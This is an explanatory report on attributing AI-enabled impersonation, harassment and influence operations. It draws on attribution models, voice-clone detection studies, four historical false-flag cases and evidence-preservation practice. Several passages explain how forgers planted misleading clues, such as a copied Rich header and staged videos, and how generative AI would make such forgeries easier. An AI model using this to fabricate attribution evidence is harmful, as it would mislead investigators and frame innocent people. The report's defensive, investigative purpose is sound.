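# Attributing harassment and influence operations when AI makes impersonation cheap

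## What attribution is, and which clues AI has made cheap to fake

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is responsible for an act, as when a government attributes a break-in on its computers to a foreign army. It is hardest when the people responsible hide, as they do in anonymous harassment and covert campaigns to sway the public. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, helps them hide by letting almost anyone sound, look or write like somebody else.

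In October 2026, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in what seemed to be the voice of Steve Moser, an officer of the county sheriff's office. Moser had not called. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said scammers had cloned Moser's voice and also used his picture (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*). They wanted money, according to *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026). Within the previous week, callers with similar stories about missed jury duty and arrest warrants had reached people in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Cole notes that reports from those states mention callers whose voices and tone resembled those of local officers, but do not mention AI. A skilled mimic could also produce that resemblance, and so far the only evidence of cloning in Osceola is the sheriff's statement.

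### Which machine, which operator, which sponsor

To attribute the Osceola voicemail, an investigator has to find the phone line or account that sent it, then the operator who made the call or set the software to make it, and then any sponsor. An operator is the person or team that carries out an act. A sponsor is whoever ordered the act, paid for it or knowingly enabled it, and many acts have none.

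Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* gives an example in which the question "who did it?" has several answers. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco by way of a computer in Arkansas that he has hijacked from its owner, Karen. George belongs to a Russian crime group whose head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan told Sergey over dinner about some trouble with activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but they did not talk about hacking. Karen's computer, George and perhaps Ivan are all defensible answers, and the right one depends on what the asker means to do. Blocking Karen's computer is enough to stop the attack for the moment, but a prosecutor needs to identify George, and a government that wants to prevent the next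 attack needs to know about Ivan, whose conversation with Sergey would not appear in a server log.

Investigators may fail to identify even the machine. The victim's logs show the network address of Karen's computer, and a public registry shows which internet company holds that address. A subpoena to the company may produce Karen's name, unless the company has deleted its records or shares one address among many customers. Lin adds that an address registered to someone does not prove that person was typing.

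Some investigations identify the organization responsible. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, applies Lin's scheme to a 2013 report in which the security firm Mandiant traced a hacking group from its server addresses to a persona called "ugly gorilla", then to a man named Wang Dong, and finally to the Chinese army. In a much smaller case, attribution remained incomplete even after an arrest. In October 2026, the Volusia County Sheriff's Office in Florida announced the arrest of a Georgia woman over a $15,000 scam in which callers posed as the sheriff's office. The office also linked the scheme to inmates in Georgia prisons, who keep running scams against Floridians, according to *Georgia woman arrested in $15K Volusia County sheriff impersonation scam* (Lindsay, 2026).

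### Reducing uncertainty: the Q Model

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe matching an offender to an offence as "an exercise in minimising uncertainty". In their account, a finding can be better or worse supported, and an inquiry can continue after one trail reaches a dead end. They reject the view, once common among writers on hacking, that attribution is a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve, usually because the trail stops at a forged address.

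Rid and Buchanan's Q Model divides the work into layers. On the technical layer, analysts ask how the intruders got in and what they left behind. On the operational layer, they combine those findings with non-technical information, develop competing hypotheses, and ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. On the strategic layer, senior people ask who is responsible and why, and what response would fit. The layers are kinds of work, and all three can bear on the same suspect, so they do not correspond to Lin's machine, operator and sponsor. Rid and Buchanan also refused to draw the model as a flowchart or checklist, because the analysts they consulted thought no fixed sequence could fit the variety of real cases.

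Uncertainty usually grows as attribution moves from technical questions to questions of motive. Forensic traces can settle how malicious code entered a network, but a motive is always a hypothesis. Investigators can reduce this uncertainty by widening the "aperture", the intelligence term for the range of sources they draw on, rather than by adding more technical detail. When intruders broke into US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators began with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings. Only that combination let them name the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

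The model can also make the people at the top question the people below. In an example Rid and Buchanan invented, Saudi investigators discover that a few local Shia activists carried out an attack, and assume without adequate evidence that Iran directed them. Anyone planting a clue would do well to choose one that confirms such an assumption.

Grindal and colleagues complain that the Q Model is hardly a model and more a drawing of its authors' ideas. The criticism has some merit, because the model includes questions for investigators to ask but no rule for how much weight to give any answer. It also suits governments better than private citizens. Rid and Buchanan observe that the effort put into an investigation depends on the damage done, and that an incident with no visible damage may not be investigated at all. A victim of harassment who has lost no money may therefore never learn even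 which account to blame.

### The evidence and who holds it

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence about these operations into a grid by type and source, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) applies the grid to Russian campaigns about Ukraine. Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces. Behavioural evidence consists of patterns in how people run an operation, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Contextual evidence covers content, timing and apparent motive. Each type can come from open sources, a company's private data or secret intelligence.

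| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (journalists, researchers, anyone) | Who registered a website; its network address; company ownership | Accounts that post the same item within moments of each other | The story told, its language, its timing, who gains from it |
| Proprietary (platforms, security firms) | A platform's internal account and connection data | Fuller activity data, including what outsiders cannot see | Resemblance to networks the platform removed earlier |
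| Classified (governments) | Intercepted signals; company data obtained by warrant | Intercepts and informants that reveal how a team works | Secret assessments of a rival state's aims |

The grid also has a column for legal and ethical assessment, which covers whether to accuse anyone. AI companies have recently joined the middle row, because a provider (a company that runs an AI model for others to use) may hold the account details, payment records, prompts and outputs of the person who made a fake.

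Very few people can see the evidence in more than one row. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations and found that only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 cited somebody else's, ten added evidence to somebody else's, and four made none. Typically a platform identifies the culprit from its own data, names it and removes the accounts. Outside researchers then rebuild the case from public posts, but they cannot check the data that the platform relied on. Smith and colleagues add that platforms cut back researchers' access further in 2024 and 2025. This limited access matters more now than it did in 2022, because the open row relies heavily on posts, narratives and language, all of which text generators can produce.

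The grid fits harassment of one person less neatly. *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call* (Patton, 2026) describes a call that a parent in Boone County, Missouri, answered in July 2026. The phone displayed the daughter's name and number. A voice like the daughter's said that kidnappers were holding her at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded money. An investigator has only one call to study and no network of accounts. But the caller knew whose daughter to imitate and had her number and a sample of her voice. The investigator can ask who had all three, though a family's social media pages might supply them.

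Influence operations produce plenty of material, but the people who plant a story are hard to tell apart from those who believe it and repeat it. One campaign that Smith and colleagues examined, for example, spread the false claim that Poland wants to annex western Ukraine. Taking part in public debate is also legal, as Pamment and Smith point out, unlike breaking into a network, so the police may have no reason to investigate.

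### What a clue is worth

The harder a clue would be for an impostor to fake, the more weight it deserves. A grid of evidence types does not show this difference. A displayed phone number and a bank transfer are both technical evidence, but the Boone County call shows how little weight the number deserves.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) applies this to institutions. Banks, courts and newsrooms designed their checks when a matching voice, a plausible document or a persona that stayed consistent over time was hard to fabricate and therefore informative. In the Osceola case, when only Moser and perhaps a rare mimic could produce Moser's voice, a voicemail in that voice was good evidence that Moser had called. Once any caller can produce it, the voicemail is about as likely to come from an impostor as from Moser, so it no longer helps identify the caller.

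Voice cloning also leaves investigators with much less evidence about who is speaking. When an impostor doesn't use a clone, a recording captures their own voice, which can reveal an accent, a rough age and sometimes a quality that an acquaintance would recognise.

How hard a clue is to fake also depends on the faker's resources. Rid and Buchanan warned in 2014 that a sophisticated operator could easily fake working hours and traces of language in malicious code. Grindal and colleagues mention the CIA's leaked Marble Framework, which commentators described as able to make code look as though Russian or Farsi speakers had written it. Such clues were therefore never strong evidence against a well-funded intelligence service. AI has weakened them most in cases where the suspects are former partners, petty fraudsters or small political groups, who five years ago could not have hired a forger,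 a voice actor and a native speaker for an afternoon.

A clue that is easy to fake can still be useful if an impostor doesn't think to fake it. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a request for technical help that included an email address containing his real name. Investigators value such mistakes because nobody wants to make them, but an impostor who knows this can stage one.

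### Voices and faces: the current figures

Cloning a voice takes a recording of the target and a commercial tool. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, needed about four minutes of each person's speech and a service they class as low-cost. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used a newer commercial system with clips averaging about twelve seconds. The recording is harder to get than the tool, but anyone who has given an interview or posted a video has supplied one.

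Lavan and colleagues asked 50 listeners to label recordings as human or AI-generated. The listeners called the voice clones human 58% of the time and the real people human 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. For a second group, who heard a wider mix of voices, the figures were 70% and 72%. In a separate test, listeners called AI voices that weren't modelled on a particular person human 41% of the time, against 81% for real speakers. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from both the real and cloned recordings, which may have made the real people sound a little less human.

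An impostor's voice must not only sound human but also pass for a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), the median listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person on 83% of trials, compared with only 11% for two different but similar speakers. Tang and Groh's newer and much larger test, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures, found lower numbers.

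| Pair of recordings (Tang and Groh) | Listeners who judged them the same person |
|---|---|
| Two different real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 26% |

The clone's 59% is best compared with the real person's 69%, not with 100%, because people sound different from one occasion to the next and listeners often fail to match two recordings of the same stranger. The ten-point gap matters little to a fraudster who leaves a hundred voicemails, since only some of them need to work.

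In more than three quarters of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker. The Osceola voicemail was similar because few residents know what a given officer sounds like, and the cloned voice may have added little to the name and picture. The Boone County call was different because it went to a parent. Listeners match familiar voices better than unfamiliar ones, so a parent should be harder to fool, but no experiment reproduces the conditions of a kidnapping call.

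Scam scripts don't make AI voices easier to spot either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 short scam openings to 22 people, who correctly judged whether the speaker was AI or human 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. With so few people and only two synthetic voices, the exact figure means little, but the result agrees with the wider literature. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided human detection is unreliable, and reports a large study in which listeners with IT experience did no better than others. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), listeners can still detect synthetic speech to some extent, but too inconsistently to be relied on.

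There are fewer figures for faces than for voices. Lavan and colleagues cite several experiments in which people judged AI-generated face images to be human more often than photographs of real people, but they did not find this effect for voices overall. The face experiments used still images, and there are no comparable rates for live video, only individual cases. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, which fraudsters had assembled from public footage and audio. Cole reports a similar fraud by voice alone, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February 2026 and a private bank ended up transferring $108 million.

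### Documents, language, personas and style

Most of the evidence that AI has made the other clues easy to fake comes from demonstrations. Ferrara describes one from January 2024, in which members of an online forum for the image generator Stable Diffusion invented people and produced proofs of identity for them. This shows that amateurs can make fake proofs of identity, but not how often a bank would accept them.

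Investigators used to treat language as a clue to who operators were. They looked for telltale errors in fraudulent emails and took native slang as a sign of a native speaker. In 2014 the security firm Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers were behind a spying program, partly because its code contained slang that the firm thought a foreigner would be unlikely to use. A language model can now supply fluent text and local slang to anyone who asks. Ferrara adds that such tools can copy the manner of an institution, a community or an individual, which could make writing style a less reliable clue too. Of these clues, style is probably the hardest to imitate well over many messages.

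Personas may be the biggest loss, because investigators have relied on them to link a machine to a person. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link the handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. Military hats, portraits and the view of neighbouring buildings in an online photo album then tied Chen to a Shanghai building that housed a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this work convincing. Today an impostor could generate such an album in an evening. An investigator would want to know when the photographs went online and from which account, and only the hosting company can answer that.

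### What still costs an impostor

Payments are harder to fake than speech. An impostor can fabricate another person's words for almost no money, but planting a payment requires moving real money through an account with its own records, and a fraudster has to collect the money for the scam to succeed. Smith and colleagues therefore count transactions and advertising accounts among the technical traces that can expose who funds an operation.

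Servers, web domains and phone lines also require money and effort, so operators reuse them from one operation to the next. Rid and Buchanan distinguish between infrastructure that an attacker hijacks, rents or owns. A rented server may lead investigators to the provider's registration records, and an owned one to a physical place, but a hijacked one leads to the person it was taken from. Investigators should therefore give little weight to a single message from someone's machine and much more to months of steady control over it.

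Non-public knowledge sharply narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, depended on details of the plant's equipment that hardly any outsider had, and its makers must have tested it on similar machines. Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments could have managed this. The same reasoning applies within a household. If an anonymous message mentions a conversation held in a kitchen last Tuesday, its sender was there, knows someone who was, or has access to a device in the room. A text generator could only guess at such details.

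Physical presence is the hardest clue to fake, because someone has to collect an envelope or photograph a house, and may be caught on camera or seen by a witness. A sponsor with money can hire someone to do this, but that price has fallen much less than the price of faking a voice.

### Impersonation, anonymity and false flags

An operator can use the same cheap tools to hide in different ways. Anonymity means giving no name. Lin's example is Tor, a system that encrypts traffic and passes it through many computers around the world so that it can't be traced to anyone. Impersonation means posing as a particular real person or organisation, as the Osceola caller did. Moser's denial is enough to expose the call, but the caller only needed the resident to trust Moser until the money had moved.

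In a false flag, the operator stages an act to deceive investigators into blaming a third party. Lin describes an office in which a spreadsheet vanishes from the computer of an employee named Bill. Network records show that the computer of Susan, Bill's supervisor, deleted it the evening before. Susan denies it. She may be lying or have forgotten, or an intruder may have used her computer. If the intruder wanted her to lose her job, it is a false flag, but if the intruder only needed a way in, her involvement is incidental, like Karen's. The network records look the same in both cases.

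Easy imitation makes Susan's position worse, because the intruder could now add emails in her style and a voicemail in her voice. It also helps her if she is guilty, because she can claim that a genuine voicemail is fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend, and it grows as people learn how good fakes have become.

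## How earlier false flags were made and exposed

Lin invented the story of Susan's computer, but governments have staged false flags, and investigators have publicly explained how they exposed some of them. In each of the four cases below, all of which predate cheap generative AI, an operator threatened or attacked somebody under another group's name and had to forge the evidence by hand.

### Letters from the Ku Klux Klan, 1984

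In early July 1984, a few weeks before the Los Angeles Olympics, Olympic committees in Asia and Africa received letters in the name of the Ku Klux Klan. Their heading declared the Olympics "for whites only", according to Sports Illustrated's *Past Interference* (2020), and the writer threatened to shoot and lynch athletes who came. The letters appeared to support the Soviet Union, which was boycotting the Games and claimed that groups inside the United States threatened its athletes.

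The CIA suspected a forgery within about two weeks. In the CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984), a secret memo of 17 July, analysts gave nine reasons for blaming the Soviet Union:

- Two were about language. The grammar contained mistakes that a native speaker would not make, and the writer had put a hyphen between "Ku" and "Klux" and left out the longer titles that Klan groups normally use.
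- Three were about method. The letters surfaced in many countries at once, they coincided with a visit to Malaysia by the US secretary of state and his press corps, and Soviet media picked up the story very quickly.
- Two were about the Klan. The FBI had no sign that it was involved, and it had never targeted Asians or shown any interest in who came to the Games from the Third World.
- Two were about the recipients. The sender had the committees' correct addresses, in some cases down to the post office box, and had written to none of the pro-Soviet Asian and African countries that were boycotting.

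Some of these reasons are much better than others. The bad grammar makes an American author unlikely, but it does not show that the author was Soviet. Soviet media would have repeated a genuine Klan threat just as eagerly as a forged one. A real racist who wanted to keep athletes away would also have ignored countries that were not sending any. The case depends on how many of the nine reasons fit one suspect who had a motive, routinely planted stories abroad and, the CIA believed, had sent a similar mailing to European newspapers in late June.

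On 6 August, about a month after the letters, Attorney General William French Smith publicly blamed the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, citing linguistic and forensic analysis (US Department of Justice, 1984, *Remarks of the Attorney General Before the American Bar Association*). He withheld the details for fear of helping the forgers improve. Smith and the FBI's director told reporters that the government had "hard information" about the letters, which by then had gone to 20 countries (Barbash, 1984, *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*), but outsiders could not check it.

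Smith was right to worry about teaching the forgers how to improve. According to *KGB's Attempts at Political Forgery* (Anderson and Van Atta, 1985), newspapers pointed out that real Klan groups have titles such as "Invisible Empire of the Ku Klux Klan". The Soviet news agency Tass promptly reported that the letters had been signed "Invisible Empire".

### The CyberCaliphate, 2015

On 10 February 2015, Angela Ricketts, the wife of a US soldier, received a Facebook message that read "Bloody Valentine's Day!" The senders claimed to have hacked her phone and computer and to know everything about her husband and children. Four other military spouses received threats the same morning. One of them, Liz Snell, took her children to a hotel for two nights after the hackers posted threats from her charity's Twitter account.

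The senders called themselves the CyberCaliphate and posed as supporters of Islamic State. A few weeks earlier, CNN had quoted all five women in a story about the CyberCaliphate's hijacking of a military Twitter feed, so the women assumed the messages were revenge. Because the story had already made that motive plausible, the senders had to fake little more than a name and a way of speaking.

On 8 April, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde's channels off the air and put the same name on its website and Facebook page. Jihadists had murdered 17 people in France that January, and the interior minister said the evidence suggested terrorism. Guillaume Poupard, head of France's cybersecurity agency, advised caution about the origin of the attack. According to *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack*, the intruders had been exploring the network since 23 January, so they were already inside when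 the five women received their threats.

The CyberCaliphate posed as an Islamist group, but its servers linked it to Russian hackers. In June 2015 the security firm FireEye told BuzzFeed News, for *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV*, that the group's website was in the same block of internet addresses as servers of APT28, a Russian hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. The website also used a server and a registrar that APT28 had used before. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that by then a French judicial source was saying Islamist militants were no longer the main lead.

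Nobody corrected the women's belief that Islamic State sympathisers had threatened them until Associated Press reporter Raphael Satter contacted them in 2018. His evidence, described in CBS News' *Russian Threatened American Military Wives By Posing As IS Hackers*, was a list of 4,700 Gmail addresses that APT28 had tried to break into. The security firm Secureworks had compiled the list by monitoring the group's use of Bitly, a link-shortening service. The hackers had tried to break into the women's accounts at around the time of the threats.

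The list is good evidence that APT28 was interested in the women, but it does not show who wrote the messages. APT28 was spying on many people in the military, so a soldier's wife who spoke to the press might have been on the list anyway. Secureworks also dated the campaign to at least March 2015, a month after the threats, in Sophos' *IRON TWILIGHT Supports Active Measures*. The list becomes persuasive alongside the shared servers, because the two clues came from different places and an innocent explanation would have to cover both. That July, a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden still included the caveat "if substantiated".

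Governments took longer to name the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed CyberCaliphate among the names associated with the GRU. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) blamed the GRU for the TV5Monde sabotage, ten years after the broadcaster was forced off air.

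### The Proud Boys emails, 2020

Two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, registered Democrats received emails that ordered them to vote for Donald Trump "or we will come after you". Each email gave the recipient's name and street address. The sender's address seemed to belong to the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The recipients lived in Alaska, Arizona and Florida, according to Air Force OSI's *Iranian Spoofed Emails Portraying the Proud Boys* (2020).

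The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that the operators also posed as "Proud Boys volunteers" in messages to Republican members of Congress, campaign staff and journalists, warning that Democrats were about to tamper with mail-in ballots. A video with the Proud Boys logo seemed to show a hacker breaking into state voter websites and filling in ballots. The operators had staged the break-in on their own server, using data they had actually stolen from one state's website, where they had downloaded the details of more than 100,000 voters.

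In *Analysis of Wednesday's foreign election interference announcement*, Cable and Thiel traced the emails to two hijacked computers, one belonging to an Estonian textbook publisher and the other to a Saudi insurance company. They could trace the activity on the Saudi computer back only as far as a commercial VPN, a service that hides its customers' internet addresses. This evidence cast doubt on whether the Proud Boys had sent the emails, but it did not identify another sender.

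The video was more useful because, although the operators had blurred parts of it, one frame 28 seconds in showed the full internet address of the server they were pretending to attack. Investigators connected that address to earlier Iranian hacking and compared it with intercepted communications, according to the Reuters report *‘Dumb Mistake’ Exposed Iranian Hand Behind Fake Proud Boys US Election Emails* (2020), published in The Algemeiner. On 21 October, a day after news of the emails broke, the US director of national intelligence publicly blamed Iran.

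"Either they made a dumb mistake or wanted to get caught," a senior official told Reuters. The official ruled out a second false flag meant to frame Iran because of the other evidence. Without that evidence, there would have been serious doubt, since anyone trying to frame Iran could have deliberately shown a server linked to it in a public video. Cable and Thiel, who had found and reported the server's address, said they could not independently attribute the campaign to Iran.

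Thirteen months later, in *U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Two Iranian Nationals*, the US Department of Justice named two men who had been contractors for an Iranian company that had worked for its government. Iran had denied the accusation in 2020.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a file-erasing program spread through the organisers' computers. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Ski lifts stopped at a nearby resort. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer.

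Olympic Destroyer's makers wanted to fool the analysts who would take it apart, and at first the analysts disagreed. One firm saw links to Chinese hacking groups, while others saw similarities to the Lazarus Group, which researchers tie to North Korea. Some of these resemblances may have been accidental. As Cisco Talos pointed out, the program shared 18.5% of its code with a tool used by one of the Chinese groups, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a password-stealing program anyone can download.

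The clue that looked strongest by far was the Rich header, a small record that Microsoft's standard tools write into a Windows program when they build it. It lists the tools used, their version numbers and how many pieces each one contributed, so two programs with identical headers probably came from the same developers. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component exactly matched the one in a known Lazarus program and no other file in Kaspersky's collection.

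Kaspersky's researchers found the header match on 13 February and, as they later wrote, thought it too good to be true. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* gives their other reasons for doubt. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, while this one used "123". North Korea also had little to gain from the attack, since Kim Jong-un's sister was at the ceremony.

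Kaspersky analysts compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software, but the program began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist when version 6 came out. No ordinary build could have produced this mismatch, so somebody must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The analysts also found a second copy of the eraser, apparently built nearly two hours after the attack began, with a header that matched its contents. They concluded that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to fake the header in that copy.

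Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March, according to the references in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from NATO's cyber defence centre. Clearing Lazarus had taken a month, and the real operator was still unknown. Kaspersky had traced a server in Argentina through a Bulgarian reseller, a buyer using a VPN in Norway and a web domain with a Swedish address to a small network in Kazakhstan, but could trace it no further. The buyer's choice of services resembled APT28's habits, but Kaspersky refused to name APT28 as the operator because someone might have been framing it too.

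That caution was sensible, because the habits pointed to the right agency but the wrong team. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (October 2020) announced charges against members of the GRU's Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm and track separately from APT28. Prosecutors said the attack was retaliation after Russia's athletes lost the right to compete under their flag. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) rated the unit's responsibility at 95% or higher and said it had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers.

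### Which clues misled investigators

| Case | People threatened or deceived | Scapegoat | Forgery | What gave it away | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klan letters, 1984 | Asian and African athletes | Ku Klux Klan | Letters | Grammar, the Klan's name, choice of recipients, Soviet routine | About a month to a public accusation |
| CyberCaliphate, 2015 | Five military spouses; TV5Monde | Islamic State | Name, logo, threats | Shared servers; list of 4,700 targets | Two months for TV5Monde; three years for the spouses |
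| Proud Boys emails, 2020 | Democratic voters; Republican officials | Proud Boys | Sender address, logo, staged video | One unblurred frame, plus intercepts | One day; 13 months to charges |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Malware analysts | Lazarus Group; Chinese groups | Header and code features | Header that did not fit the program | A month to clear Lazarus; 32 months to charges |

One possible rule from this table is to ignore the content, where the lie is, and rely on the servers, the choice of targets and the technical mistakes, though this may not always work. The CyberCaliphate case fits the rule well. The threats appeared to come from Islamic State, but the servers and the target list pointed to Russia.

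The other three fit less well. In 1984 the content helped expose the forgery, because the writer's English was poor and the Klan's name was wrong. Even at TV5Monde, the jihadist messages were full of grammatical mistakes, which made French police suspicious, according to a report on Packet Storm. Technical evidence could also mislead. Anyone who trusted the mail servers in 2020 would have looked for a culprit in Saudi Arabia or Estonia, and in the Olympic Destroyer case the most impressive technical clue was forged.

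A better rule is to look for two clues that cannot both be genuine. A forger has to guess which details people will check, and spends effort on those. The 1984 forgers used the correct post office box numbers but got the Klan's name wrong. Olympic Destroyer's makers copied a header that few analysts had heard of, betting that someone would find it, but did not make the rest of the program consistent with it. Kaspersky detected the forgery by checking whether the header could belong to that program. The same consistency check works on any kind of evidence.

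An inconsistency shows that somebody planted a clue, but it seldom shows who. Kaspersky proved that the header was false but could not name the operator. US officials did name the operators in 1984 and 2020, but they had secret evidence. Cisco Talos noted in its analysis of Olympic Destroyer that the agencies with the most useful evidence, such as intercepts and informants, may be the least willing to share it.

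### Only exposed forgeries are on record

All four forgers made a mistake that investigators could find, but this is weak evidence that most forgers do. A false flag without such a mistake would not be in the table, because historians would have attributed it to the group that was blamed or left it unsolved. If only one false flag in ten contained a detectable slip, and investigators caught every one of those, every known case would still contain a slip.

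Officials who work on forgeries can easily forget that they know only about the ones that were detected. In 1985 Anderson and Van Atta wrote that the KGB frequently turned out crude fakes that were easy to expose, and they listed the usual faults, such as wrong job titles and stilted English. They based this on the fakes they knew about, and would have taken a well-made forgery for a real document.

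Archives partly solve the problem, because a spy agency's own files can include forgeries that nobody caught. The Wilson Center has published notes from KGB files that describe a pamphlet the KGB wrote in the name of BAS, a South Tyrolean separatist group. The pamphlet became evidence in the Austrian trial of the BAS leader Norbert Burger. In another operation, the KGB used much the same method as in the Klan letters, sending a letter supposedly from Ukrainian nationalist émigrés that threatened reprisals against French Zionists.

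The known cases also overrepresent some kinds of operators. The four accused operators worked for the Soviet Union, Russia or, allegedly, an Iranian contractor, and their accusers were mostly Western governments, companies and reporters. A false flag by a Western service would be less likely to appear among these cases. So would one by a jealous colleague, because intelligence agencies do not usually investigate office emails.

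The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the servers that led to the accepted answer in the CyberCaliphate case are a large part of the reason for believing it. The attributions rest on assessments and criminal charges, with no confession or verdict to check them against. Kaspersky's finding about the header is the exception, because anyone with the file can repeat the comparison. The four cases therefore show how an exposure can work but are poor evidence of how often one happens.

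### What the same forgeries would take today

The Klan letters would be the easiest to improve with AI. A language model can write fluent English and imitate how Klan groups style themselves, so two of the CIA's nine reasons for attributing the letters to the Soviets would disappear. The correct addresses would mean little now that organisations publish their contact details online. The timing, the choice of recipients and the speed with which a friendly press repeated the story would remain, but those were the weaker half of the argument. Someone would still have to post paper letters, though a modern forger would probably send email.

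AI would make the CyberCaliphate's death threats easier to reproduce, but it would help less with the attack on TV5Monde. Sending a convincing threat in a jihadist's style now takes an account and a text generator, and a fake voice or video could make it more frightening. Taking a broadcaster off the air still requires access to its network and servers. But it was the TV5Monde attack that brought in the French cybersecurity agency and drew FireEye's attention to the website. A harasser who only threatened five private citizens might never attract such skilled investigators.

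With AI-generated video, the operators in the Proud Boys case would still need a list of voters and a way to send tens of thousands of emails, but they would no longer need to film a real screen. The video could not accidentally reveal a real server's address through incomplete blurring, so investigators would lose the clue they matched with the intercepts. The public would then have only the government's word and Cable and Thiel's evidence, which led no further than a VPN.

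Of these false flags, Olympic Destroyer depended least on anything that generative AI has made easy. Copying the header was a simple edit in 2018, but making the whole program match it would have meant building the program with the old tools that Lazarus used. A skilled programmer could have done that then, and a coding model would probably make it quicker now. Analysts can still compare a header with its program, but since Kaspersky published its method, a match is weaker evidence that the header is genuine. A forger would still have to get a server, and the buyer in this case used a Bulgarian reseller that kept a name, an email address and a date of purchase.

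## Securing the evidence and testing whether it is genuine

Evidence of a threat to a private person often disappears quickly. Phone companies delete old voicemails, messaging apps can erase messages on a timer, and a platform may purge the data of an account it removes. The person who received the threat is often the only one who can save the evidence, and may have only a few days to do it. If the message suggests that somebody is in immediate danger, calling the police comes before saving it.

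### What to keep, and what each item can prove

Many people respond to a threat by taking a screenshot and deleting the message. A screenshot leaves out the message's routing data, and anyone with an image editor can forge one. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, describes the risk in an article reproduced in a May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts. If he finds no entry matching the screenshot in a phone's message database, notifications or backups, he takes that as a strong sign of forgery, so a victim who deleted the original can look like a forger.

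| Item to keep | What it can help prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The original audio, image or video file, not a copy resent through an app | When and with what software somebody made or edited it | Whether somebody altered those details |
| The email itself, saved with its full headers (the routing lines that mail programs hide) | Which servers carried it, and whether the sender's domain vouched for it | Who typed it, since a hijacked account passes the same checks |
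| The call log, the voicemail and the phone company's own record | The time and length of the call, and which company passed it on | Who was speaking |
| The phone or computer, or a complete copy of its storage | That the message arrived when the recipient says it did | Whether what the message says is true |
| The web address and permanent ID of the sender's account | Which account sent it, even after a change of display name | Who controls the account |

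The recipient should also write down who has held each item, when they copied it and how. Investigators also record a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, which will almost certainly differ if anyone changes the file. They then work on copies and leave the original alone.

Anyone reporting an account should capture its details first, because the platform may respond by taking it down. US police can require a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days, and renew the demand once, while they seek legal authority to see them. A private person can ask a platform to preserve data but usually can't force it to without a lawyer and a lawsuit.

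Courts have already used original files to decide whether video is genuine. In a 2026 Nevada case, a man suing a casino said someone had inserted fake speech into the video of his encounter with its guards, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. The police and the casino's owner submitted sworn statements that they had handed over the raw files, the owner added a forensic analyst's report, and the judge rejected the claim. In a California housing case, file details exposed a fake video. They identified the recording device as an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account of the video required features introduced with the iPhone 15.

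A device copy can still mislead, because somebody can photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor and the phone will store it as a new and apparently genuine photo. Daniel says an experienced examiner can often spot traces of this, though not always.

### Synthetic, responsible, made by whom

Once the recipient has secured a recording, investigators have to find out whether it is synthetic, whether the person it shows or names is responsible, and who made it. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

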